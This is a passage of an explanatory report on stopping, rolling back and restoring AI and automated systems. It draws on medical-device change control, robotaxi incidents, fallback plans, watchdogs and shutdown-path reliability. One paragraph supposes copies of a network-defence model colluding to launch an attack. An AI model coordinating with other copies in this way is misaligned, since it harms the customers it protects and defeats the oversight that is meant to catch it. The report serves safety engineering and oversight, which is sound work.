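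Rollback has a further problem when an agent has acted on the outside world. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agent systems that save checkpoints, which are restorable records of an agent's state. They found that even a perfectly restored checkpoint can leave the agent in an invalid state, because mailboxes, payment systems and databases are not restored with it. An agent restored to a point before it paid an invoice may pay it again. It may also keep the record of a passed safety check while its files return to a version that nobody checked.

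Few designers have addressed what to do when restoration fails. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with persistent memory included any rollback mechanism, and that methods for undoing external effects, such as a payment or a deletion, were even rarer.

### When a changed model is still the tested one

Medical regulators have worked out in the most detail when a repaired or retrained model still counts as the one they approved. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get specified changes approved in advance. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends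 that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely effects. The guidance is not binding, and some changes still require a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

Under the FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance, a change is consistent with the plan if the plan specifies it and the manufacturer carries it out by the plan's methods, regardless of how closely the new weights resemble the old ones. In one hypothetical example, software monitors intensive-care patients for signs of instability, and the plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained version that meets those terms needs no new submission. Another version can predict instability before it begins, but the manufacturer would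 need a new submission to market it for that purpose because the plan contains no methods for testing predictions.

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed. If manufacturers compared only with the previous version and allowed a loss of two percentage points each time, sensitivity could fall by 20 points over ten updates without any update failing.

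If a new version fails its criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the plan should require the manufacturer to record the failure and not install the version. The manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. The FDA also asks how manufacturers will avoid bias if they reuse test data. Repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate model will pass by chance. If each such model has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, a developer who tries 14 of them is more likely than not to get one through. A rule on restoration should therefore limit the number of attempts as well as the time.

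A plan can authorise a repair in advance by naming drift as a trigger for retraining. But if the retrained model fails and the manufacturer does not install it, the drifted model stays in use. The guidance asks manufacturers how they will respond to unexpected performance problems and whether they will have a plan for rolling back an update, "if applicable". A hospital would need a separate rule for when to switch the drifted model off.

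Regulators elsewhere are taking a similar approach. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of medical device regulators, keeps planned changes within the device's original intended use and calls for continued monitoring of their cumulative effect. A study covering 2023 to 2025, described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, found that most makers of AI-enabled devices were not using such plans.

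### The argument for stopping

The case for shutting down a system that nobody can restore rests on four premises:

1. Tests support a system's safety only within the tested limits.
2. Outside those limits, the risk is unknown.
3. An operator may expose people to an unknown risk only briefly.
4. Stopping is safer than continuing.

Engineers routinely and reasonably treat test results as evidence of safety somewhat beyond the exact conditions tested. If a vehicle brakes well at 5°C and at 15°C, nobody doubts that it will brake at 10°C. A developer can use such reasoning to justify wider limits in advance, when other people can check it, but an operator should not use it after an alarm, under pressure to keep the service running. The reasoning is also weaker for trained models than for brakes, because models can fail on inputs that look to a person much like ones they handle well.

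If a system has already run outside its limits for weeks without trouble, the risk may not be wholly unknown. But a clean record sets only an upper bound on the failure rate, and only if any failures would have come to light by now. The argument still holds as long as nobody has shown the risk to be acceptable.

A short delay before shutdown is defensible because a repair may make the shutdown unnecessary, but that reason weakens as attempts fail. The total risk also grows with time, even if the hundredth hour is no more dangerous than the first. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each hour amounts to about 2 per cent over a day and 51 per cent over 30 days. One objection to the third premise is that people accept unknown risks for long periods, for example when they take a new drug in a trial. However, people in a trial have agreed to take part, and the researchers have rules for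 ending it early. A patient whose scan goes to a drifting model has usually not agreed to such a risk.

The last premise is the weakest, because it is false for some systems. Stopping a ventilator or an aircraft's flight controls can kill people, and if a hospital switches off a model that reads scans, its doctors may not be able to keep up. Defenders of the rule can reply that the operator should have prepared a safe state, which need not be a complete stop, and tested it as carefully as normal operation. This reply works only if such a state exists. Otherwise, the operator has to compare the danger of stopping the system with the danger of leaving it running.

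### The decision rule and the time limit

The comparison can be written as a rule: stop when

p × H > C

Here *p* is the probability that continuing will cause harm over some period, *H* is the size of that harm, and *C* is the cost of stopping for the same period, including any harm that stopping causes.

The rule yields a time limit when stopping has a one-off cost that a quick repair would avoid. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute that SMARS ran. Suppose that disconnecting it would have cost $20 million in lost business and claims from customers. The losses from continuing would have reached that amount after two minutes, so two minutes is a reasonable limit. If the repair succeeds sooner, the firm was right to wait. Otherwise, the firm loses $20 million by waiting and another $20 million by stopping, twice what it would have paid to stop at once. A firm that follows this policy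 therefore never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem.

The rule is less helpful when both the expected harm from continuing and the losses from stopping accumulate hour by hour. If the expected harm is slightly smaller than the losses in each hour, the rule never requires a shutdown, no matter how long the repair takes or how doubtful the estimate of *p* is. An operator can prevent this with a risk budget, a cap on the total extra harm expected from a departure from the tested parameters.

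Suppose a hospital model reads 20 scans an hour. In testing it missed a tumour in 1 scan in 10,000. Evidence from similar conditions suggests that outside its limits it misses no more than 11 in 10,000, so it causes up to 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 extra misses an hour. The hospital will tolerate two extra misses a year from all departures and expects four departures, which leaves a budget of 0.5 for each. If *r* is the number of extra misses an hour, *B* the budget and *D* the number of hours before the alarm, the time left for repair is

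T = B/r − D

With an alarm after 10 hours, the average for the CUSUM monitor with *h* = 5 and a shift of one standard deviation, the hospital has 0.5/0.02 − 10 = 15 hours. Other assumptions give very different limits:

| Situation | Extra misses an hour | Alarm at hour | Time left for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of at most 11 misses in 10,000 | 0.02 | 10 | 15 hours |
| Same evidence, slower monitor (*h* = 15) | 0.02 | 30 | None |
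| No evidence, so the hospital assumes that the model misses every tumour (1 scan in 100) | about 0.2 | 10 | None |
| Evidence as in the first row, and after the alarm a radiologist catches nine in ten of the extra misses | 0.02, then 0.002 | 10 | 150 hours |

A limit of "none" means the hospital should stop the model as soon as the alarm sounds, because the budget is already used up. The slower monitor almost never gives a false alarm, but its delay leaves no time for repair. The radiologist extends the limit tenfold, much as a second working pump train allows a reactor crew 72 hours. All these limits are somewhat generous, because a monitor often takes longer than its average to raise an alarm and the shutdown takes time. A careful operator would use a detection delay that the monitor rarely exceeds instead of the average.

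The result depends heavily on the assumed miss rate, which the hospital cannot measure during the emergency. To confirm a bound of 11 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, radiologists would have to re-read about 2,700 scans without finding a miss. At 20 scans an hour, those would take more than five days to arrive. The hospital therefore has to gather the evidence before the departure or use the pessimistic figure.

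### What to show before restart

Before restarting, the operator should be able to explain what went wrong, and the explanation should cover more than the latest incident. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes. The firm fixed that system and added a checklist item, but the SEC criticised it for not considering whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, recommends testing whether a repair also deals with nearby weaknesses, and watching for recurrence over the long term.

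The operator should also show that every machine runs the version that passed the tests, since checking only the seven correctly updated SMARS servers would have missed the fault on the eighth. For an agent, the check includes its stored notes and files. Someone also has to compare the agent's records with the outside world to find out which payments and messages have already gone out.

The restored version then has to pass the original tests and new ones for the conditions that caused the departure. If the hospital wants 95 per cent confidence that its model is back to 1 miss in 10,000 scans, it needs about 30,000 scans without a miss, or roughly two months' work. Old scans with known diagnoses can supply most of these if a software fault caused the problem, but they are much less useful if the cause was a new scanner, because they came from a different machine. In that case the hospital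 could restart the model with a radiologist reading every scan, and stop this check only when it has enough results.

A gradual restart tests the system only on the inputs it receives during the restart. Knight installed its new code over several days, but the trading programme that used the flag did not begin until 1 August, so the earlier days could not reveal the fault. An operator should send the restarted system the kind of input that caused the failure, with its outputs disconnected from the real world, and check that the alarm and the shutdown control both respond.

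Someone other than the repair team should judge the results, because the team has an interest in declaring success. Knight's settlement required it to hire an independent consultant, who would review its software development, risk controls and incident response and send the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time. The review came more than a year after the failure, so it was not a condition of restart, but an operator could use the same arrangement before switching a system back on.

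## What state to stop in, and when stopping does harm

An operator who gives up on a repair has to choose a state to stop the system in. Switching off is fine for a model that sorts insurance claims, because the claims can wait. A car on a motorway keeps moving when its software stops, so "off" is not a safe state for it.

### Fail-safe, fail-secure, fail-operational and graceful degradation

A railway signal is fail-safe, which means that a fault puts it in its safe state without further action. The safe state is red, because trains can wait. In a common design, a small current runs through the rails and holds a relay closed while the track is empty. A train's wheels short the circuit, which opens the relay and turns the signal red. A cut wire or a power failure has the same effect.

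A fail-secure device keeps protecting something when it fails. For example, the electric lock on a hospital's drug store stays locked in a power cut to keep thieves out. A fire exit needs a lock that releases in a power cut so that people aren't trapped, which means two identical doors can need opposite safe states.

An aircraft's flight controls have no safe "off" state in the air, so they have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep an essential function running after a fault. In a simple design, three computers calculate each movement of the control surfaces and the aircraft follows the majority, so one faulty computer is outvoted. If a second computer fails, the remaining two may disagree, and a vote cannot settle which is right. Three computers running the same program would share its bugs, so designers often give each computer different hardware and software.

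Graceful degradation means giving up functions in stages. If low sun blinds a car's camera, the car can switch off its steering assistance, warn the driver and keep its radar-based emergency braking. This design relies on the driver being ready to steer.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take over, so when it leaves its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for, its software has to bring it to a "minimal risk condition". J3016, the vocabulary of automated driving published by the engineering standards body SAE, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

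The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the risk need not be minimal, so a car that stops in the fast lane could meet the definition. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, describes four years of pushing for "a floor", a minimum standard that a stop would have to meet to count as a minimal risk condition. Smith also expects the term to change to "mitigated risk condition", and drafters of a United Nations text make a similar change in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)*.

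A better stopping place usually takes more driving, and the car does that driving outside its tested parameters. Let *r* be the risk of a crash per minute of further driving, *t* the minutes needed to reach a stopping place, and *s* the risk of standing there until help arrives. For small risks, the total is about

r × t + s

and the safest place is the one with the lowest total. Suppose that standing in a motorway lane carries a 1 per cent risk, standing on the shoulder 0.1 per cent, and parking beyond the next exit almost none. These figures are invented, but they show how the answer changes with *r*:

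| Risk per minute of further driving | Stop in the lane at once | Shoulder, half a minute away | Next exit, five minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 25 | 1% | about 2% | about 20% |

A car with a minor sensor fault should drive to the exit, but one that has lost nearly all its sensing should stop where it is, even though the lane is the worst place to stop. A single fixed manoeuvre will therefore be wrong in some cases, and the right manoeuvre for one value of *r* can be dangerous if the software has misjudged *r*.

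### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, made this kind of error in San Francisco. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of the Cruise car. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from reports that Cruise had commissioned, and recommends assuming that they present the company as favourably as possible.

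| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it; immediate braking would have avoided contact |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
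| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a mode that slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and so commanded the car to pull out of traffic. It should have stayed still. The remote staff connected when the car was already moving. The car stopped early only because the trapped pedestrian's legs made a wheel slip; otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

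Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged designers to favour pulling over. Koopman recommends that after any collision the car wait briefly for remote help, and not move until its software has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone under the car. In terms of the formula, the risk of moving after hitting something unidentified is high, however much the stop delays the traffic behind.

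Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week would have one every 10 to 100 weeks. The recall covered 950 units of the driving system. With the new software, the car would have stayed still.

Cruise paused its driverless fleet 24 days after the crash, and two days after the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits. Koopman criticises the company for not standing the fleet down sooner. Its chief executive had called the crash an "extremely rare event". Rarity was a weak reason to keep operating without drivers, because every car ran the same collision software and Cruise had not yet worked out when the fault could recur. The company kept its test fleet running with safety drivers and the corrected software, a form of graceful degradation.

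### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, later described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for an answer.

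The cars had few problems during the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume and answers slowed, so some cars stood at junctions. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Waymo suspended rides about nine minutes later.

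Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the Commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a city hearing, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops as vehicles.

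The same summary gives a better measure of the harm. People had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Waiting at a dark junction is a cautious choice for a single car, but it caused trouble when hundreds of cars did it within the same hour. Suppose remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour and 900 arrive. After one hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will take half an hour to reach the front. Waiting cars then block other cars, as Smith observed, so staff may have to clear them in a particular order. In the formula, *s* now depends on more than the stopping place, because each stopped car makes it worse for the others. Waymo would not disclose its ratio of remote staff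 to cars at the hearing.

Even the fleet-wide stop required cars that could still drive. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo told them to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Cutting off their driving software at 5:55 p.m. would have stopped each one where it was. The company has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so its cars need less confirmation there.

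Smith would class a car that waits for help as "level 4", meaning it needs no human to take over, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at level 3, where the system depends on a person to respond. On that view, the remote staff were part of the safety system, which failed when they fell behind.

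### Mass stoppages and new rules in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, and could not move (The Express Tribune, 2026). The police attributed this to a "system failure". According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), the suspected failure triggered safety stops, which left some passengers on an expressway. There were minor collisions but no injuries. The Republic reported that one passenger saw a message saying staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came.

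If that explanation is right, the cars' fail-safe mechanism worked as its designers intended and endangered passengers by doing so. Outsiders cannot check the explanation because neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April. Three agencies also called on local governments to carry out reviews, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Hundreds of Baidu's cars left the streets of Wuhan. The review ended in late June, and some cities began issuing permits again.

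California changed its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to manual override systems. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. That limit applies only to sending the instruction, so a car stuck behind other cars may still be there when the two minutes are up. Companies must also report data on immobilised vehicles. Some of these provisions took effect at once and others are being phased in.

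The United Nations' June rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to show through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In April, SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) noted a gap in the draft rules' reporting duties. A manufacturer would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but not one that reached the condition in an unsafe place. On that reading, a car that made a controlled stop in an expressway lane would not appear in the reports. California's count of immobilised vehicles is cruder but would be more likely to include such a car.

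Regulators can also order a partial stop. In November 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo from freeways after its cars had entered work zones, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then restricted freeway driving across the United States (Digital Journal, 2026, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*), but its cars could still carry passengers on ordinary streets. A partial stop suits a fault that depends on the type of road, because a car can recognise which type it is on, and it avoids stopping the whole fleet.

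A stopped car also needs power. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked roads for hours. Engineers therefore have to specify both the safe state and how long it lasts.

### AI that other services depend on

Stopping an AI system can also do harm when other people's work depends on it. For example, if a model that inspects a company's network traffic and blocks attacks stops, the network can let all traffic through, including attacks, or block everything, which halts the business. Attackers could provoke the shutdown by sending strange traffic until the drift monitor raises an alarm. A more sensible fallback is to allow a fixed list of connections and have people review the rest.

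In a hospital, the safe state depends on how long the work can wait. Routine scans can wait overnight, but a scan for a suspected stroke needs reading within minutes. Instructions for switching off a hospital's scan-reading model should therefore also require staff to send urgent cases to radiologists first and delay the others.

A power grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. If an AI only plans which power stations will run tomorrow, operators can shut it down and follow the existing plan for a few hours while they write a new one. If it controls equipment directly, simpler automatic controls have to take over as soon as it stops. Two AI systems in the same control room may therefore need different safe states.

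Knight Capital's order router should have stopped within minutes, but stopping a trading system does not remove the shares it has already bought. If a program stops after buying shares but before making the offsetting trade, the firm stays exposed to changes in their price. The safe state for a trading system would be to send no new orders, cancel the open ones and pass the positions to a trader. Switching off a whole data centre would be worse. According to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, it could interrupt settlement, risk calculations and services to unrelated customers, while a system spread over several sites might keep running elsewhere.

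Some opponents of kill switch laws expect the switch itself to cause a catastrophe, as in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*. That fear is reasonable if the system's only alternative state is "off", but much less so if the operator has another tested state ready.

### Why all users lose a model at once

Most organisations that use a large AI model send requests over the internet to a provider, which runs the same weights for thousands of customers. When the provider stops the model, all of those customers lose access at once.

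Suppose that 100 hospitals each run a separate scan-reading system, and that each system is out of service on 1 per cent of days. On an average day one system is out. If the failures are independent, more than five are out on only about one day in five years, so a shared team of radiologists large enough to cover five hospitals would almost always suffice. Now suppose that all 100 hospitals use one hosted model that is unavailable on 1 per cent of days. Each hospital loses as many days as before, but all 100 lose the same three or four days a year, and the shared team can cover only five of them.

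A contract with a second provider helps less than it seems to. If thousands of customers have the same backup, they will all send it their requests in the same minute, and the backup may fail as Waymo's remote staff did. The backup provider has to reserve capacity for them, and someone has to pay for that capacity even in years when it isn't used.

The cause of the departure should determine how many customers lose the service. If the cause is one hospital's new scanner, the provider can keep the service running for its other customers. If an update has damaged the model, the provider has grounds to stop it everywhere, and every customer will need a fallback on the same day.

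### The proposal for required fallback plans

Under a proposal known as "safe fallback", regulators would require AI providers to plan, for each important use of a model, how to withdraw it quickly and keep the work going with something weaker but more reliable, such as an older model, ordinary software or people. The nearest precedent is the requirement that hospitals have backup power. The proposal would not have to cover every use, since a student who uses a chatbot as a tutor can do without it for a day.

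In the proposal's main example, written before GPT-5 existed, GPT-5 monitors company networks for attacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of the model are working together to launch an attack of their own. It sends its cyber-defence customers a fallback notice and immediately routes their requests to the older GPT-4, with instructions rewritten to suit that model. OpenAI also makes its monitoring more sensitive to attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and the customers call in human security experts. Depending on the threat, OpenAI may move other kinds of work to GPT-4 too. GPT-5 returns to service only after investigators understand the problem and engineers have fixed it. OpenAI and its customers have agreed and tested all these steps beforehand.

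The case for making this compulsory is that a provider earns money for every hour its model runs, while much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people who are not its customers. The provider therefore has too little reason to prepare for a shutdown or to order one. A fallback also reduces the losses from stopping, which are C in the rule p × H > C, so a smaller probability of harm is enough to justify a shutdown.

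Routing requests to an older model has weaknesses similar to those of a rollback. The older model may never have done this job, or may have done it with other tools and a different customer's data. If the same developer trained both models on much of the same material, they may share the fault, as three copies of a flight-control program would share a bug. Attackers who find the older model easier to fool would have a reason to trigger the fallback. The proposal largely leaves open the hardest part of the plan, which is deciding which system is safe enough to fall back to.

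Testing is probably the largest continuing cost. Each time a provider updates the newer model or a customer changes how they use it, someone has to check that the older one can still take over. Providers would also have to keep models they would otherwise retire and protect another set of weights from theft. Computing capacity may cost less than it seems, because stopping the newer model frees its processors for the older one. But the provider still needs some copies of the older model running at all times to cover the switch, and the freed processors won't help if the fault is in the data centre.

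Customers have to train staff, run drills and accept worse results during the switch, regardless of who pays for an interruption under their contracts. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for any shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026, includes a clause on backup systems.

### Would a dependable fallback make the AI unnecessary?

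An older model or a team of people can be a dependable fallback even if it would be impractical as a permanent replacement for the newer AI, since it only has to run briefly. A hospital can accept a noisy, dirty and expensive generator because it replaces the mains for hours rather than years.

An older model can be acceptable as a temporary fallback but not as a permanent replacement. Suppose the hospital whose model misses 1 tumour in 10,000 scans has an older model that misses 5 in 10,000. At 20 scans an hour around the clock, using the older model for ten days a year would cause about two extra misses, the most this hospital tolerates in a year. Using it all year would cause about 70.

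The objection is stronger when the fallback is people. If a hospital buys a model so that it can employ fewer radiologists, it will have fewer to read scans when the model is shut down. Those who remain may lose practice as the model takes over their routine cases. The hospital can keep more staff than it needs on a normal day and have them read some scans unaided, but it then loses part of the saving that justified the purchase. A hospital that uses the model to catch tumours its radiologists miss does not have this problem, because the radiologists still read the scans.

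For some tasks, no dependable fallback may exist. If attackers use AI to break into networks faster than people can react, a company may need an equally fast AI to defend itself, and an older model might not keep up. The company could pay to run a second defensive model from another developer all year, much as aircraft makers use more than one kind of computer. It could also divide its network so that staff can disconnect the most important parts and work without them for a few days. If it does neither, then when the model departs from its tested parameters, the company will have to either leave the model running or switch it off and face the attackers without it.

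## Building a shutdown path that works when needed

The shutdown path is the chain of steps that puts a system into the safe state its operator has chosen. A detector registers the departure from tested parameters, a person or a program decides to stop the system, and a mechanism such as a brake or a power switch carries out the decision. If each of these three links works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole path works only about 97 per cent of the time.

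### The time budget

A shutdown path also has to finish before the harm occurs. Large rockets carry a flight termination system, which destroys the rocket or cuts its thrust if it heads towards people. Engineers check that the system can act in time by adding up the delays. TRMC's *FTS Commonality*, a US military standard for these systems, requires the total to include the arrival of tracking data, the ground computers and displays, the safety officer's reaction, the radio transmission and the onboard equipment. Most test ranges accept up to 0.25 seconds between the command and the termination action.

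The person is by far the slowest part. Brian Hall of NASA told the journalist O'Callaghan that a human operator typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to end a flight, while an autonomous system takes milliseconds. The table combines these figures with invented but plausible ones for the first two steps:

| Step | Person decides | On-board computer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking data arrive | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
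| Processing and display | 0.3 s | 0.04 s |
| Decision | 3 to 5 s | 0.01 s |
| Command to termination action | 0.25 s | 0.25 s |
| Total | 3.75 to 5.75 s | 0.5 s |
| Distance covered at 500 metres per second | 1.9 to 2.9 km | 250 m |

The computer can protect a town two kilometres beyond the point where the rocket goes wrong, but the person probably can't. These figures fit a 1998 launch in which a Titan IV lost control after about 40 seconds and officers triggered its termination system at 45 seconds.

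A slow shutdown path also restricts flights where nothing goes wrong. TRMC warns that extra delay may rule out some trajectories or require calmer winds, because the operator has to leave more room for error. The operator of an AI system with a slow shutdown path would likewise have to set narrower limits on what the system may do.

The same calculation shows which AI systems a person can supervise. Knight Capital's $2 million limit left its staff about one second to act, so nobody could have enforced it by hand. The Cruise car would have had to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, and its remote staff took several seconds just to connect. But a hospital model that reads 20 scans an hour gets through only about three while a radiologist spends ten minutes checking an alarm. A person can decide whether to shut that model down, provided someone is on duty to answer the alarm. For the faster systems,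 people have to decide in advance by setting the limit at which a machine will act.

### Circuits, watchdogs and emergency stops

The simplest stopping action needs no decision. In a de-energise-to-stop circuit, the machine has power only while an electric current holds a switch closed. The stop button, guard door and automatic monitor are all on the same loop, and any of them can stop the machine by breaking the current.

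These circuits can still fail dangerously. A heavy current can weld the switch's contacts together, so the machine keeps its power after the loop opens. Designers therefore put two switches in series and add a check that prevents a restart if either has stuck. Any loose connection also causes a false trip. On a rocket, a false trip would destroy the vehicle, so explosive termination systems generally need power to fire. Because they depend on power, TRMC's standard calls for a dedicated power source for each of the system's two redundant halves.

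A watchdog timer stops the machine if the software freezes. It counts down from, say, half a second, and the software has to reset it before it reaches zero. But one part of a program can keep resetting the timer while the rest produces nonsense. TRMC lists faults of this kind that designers have to address, including a processor that repeatedly reads the same old data and a clock that runs slow. If the watchdog uses the same clock, it slows down too and doesn't detect the fault. Better watchdogs have their own clock and accept a reset only if the software also returns the right answer to a small calculation based on fresh data.

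Machines differ in how they should stop, and IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives the definitions from the European edition. The examples in the last column assume a robot arm carrying a sheet of glass:

| Stop category | Action | Result for the robot arm |
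|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the motors at once | The arm coasts or drops, and may let go of the glass |
| 1 | Brake under power, then cut the power | The arm halts in a controlled way and then goes dead |
| 2 | Brake under power and leave the power on | The arm halts and keeps holding the glass |

A clause quoted in a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, and to override every other function in every mode. Category 2 is not allowed because it leaves the motor powered, so the motor can start again. Category 1 relies on the controller to brake properly, but the controller may be the faulty part. A common remedy is a separate timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has stopped.

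Machine designers rely mainly on guards, speed limits and automatic trips for protection, and treat the emergency stop button as a backup. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a "complementary protective measure" that has to be within reach wherever someone might need it. A law that required only a kill switch for AI would require a backup without the main protections it is meant to supplement.

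### A simple controller in reserve

Some machines need to do more than brake or lose power to become safe, and a complex AI may be the only thing that can run them well. Engineers can then pair the AI with a much simpler controller, a pattern known as the Simplex architecture or runtime assurance. The AI has control most of the time. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety, and switches to it before that becomes impossible. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not the AI.

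For example, an AI might drive a warehouse robot at up to 2 metres per second, while the simple controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared. At top speed, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 1 metre. If the monitor checks the surroundings every 0.1 seconds and the switch takes another 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel 0.4 metres before it begins to brake. The monitor must therefore take over whenever an obstacle is within 1.4 metres. Outside that distance, the AI can move the robot in any way without hitting a stationary object.

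However, someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in the 1.2 seconds it needs to stop, so the limit grows to 3.2 metres. The robot would then hardly move in a busy aisle. Designers can reduce the distance with stronger brakes, a lower top speed or a faster monitor, but each of these adds expense or reduces performance.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the monitor's information. If a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, engineers can test it like any other instrument. If the monitor instead uses a neural network to recognise people in a camera image, the shutdown path again depends on a component that nobody can fully verify. The pattern also needs a simple controller that can take a useful action. A robot's controller can brake, and a drone's might fly it home level along a fixed route. No simple program can finish a chat assistant's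 answer to a medical question, so the only fallback is to withhold the answer.

### What IEEE 7009 asks for

In July 2024, the engineering association IEEE (2024) published IEEE 7009-2024, a general standard for fail-safe design in autonomous systems of all kinds. It sets out a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. Under the standard, developers should design these mechanisms in a "robust, transparent, and accountable manner". It is also meant for users and regulators. Wallace, the chair of the working group, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*.

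The project once had a more ambitious description. StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* lists procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely "on a scale from weak to strong", with instructions for improving a poor result. The published scope omits the sentence describing these procedures. Such a scale would have let a hospital compare the shutdown paths of two products before buying one. Older safety industries use a probability for this comparison.

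### How often a shutdown path fails

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a shutdown path does not work when someone needs it. It depends mostly on faults that give no sign, such as a seized brake that looks the same as a working one until somebody tries to use it.

A single channel, meaning one complete detector, decision unit and stopping action, might suffer a hidden dangerous fault at a rate λ of one in a million per hour. Technicians test it once a year, or every T = 8,760 hours, and repair any fault they find. A fault can appear at any point in the year, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability that the channel is dead is therefore

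λT/2 = 0.000001 × 8,760/2 ≈ 0.0044

or about 0.44 per cent. The path fails once in about 230 demands.

A second channel that can stop the system by itself makes shutdown much more reliable, as long as the two channels fail independently. At a time *t* after the last test, each channel has a probability of about λt of having failed, and the probability that both have failed is about (λt)². Averaged over the year, that probability is (λT)²/3, or 0.0026 per cent, which is one failure in about 39,000 demands.

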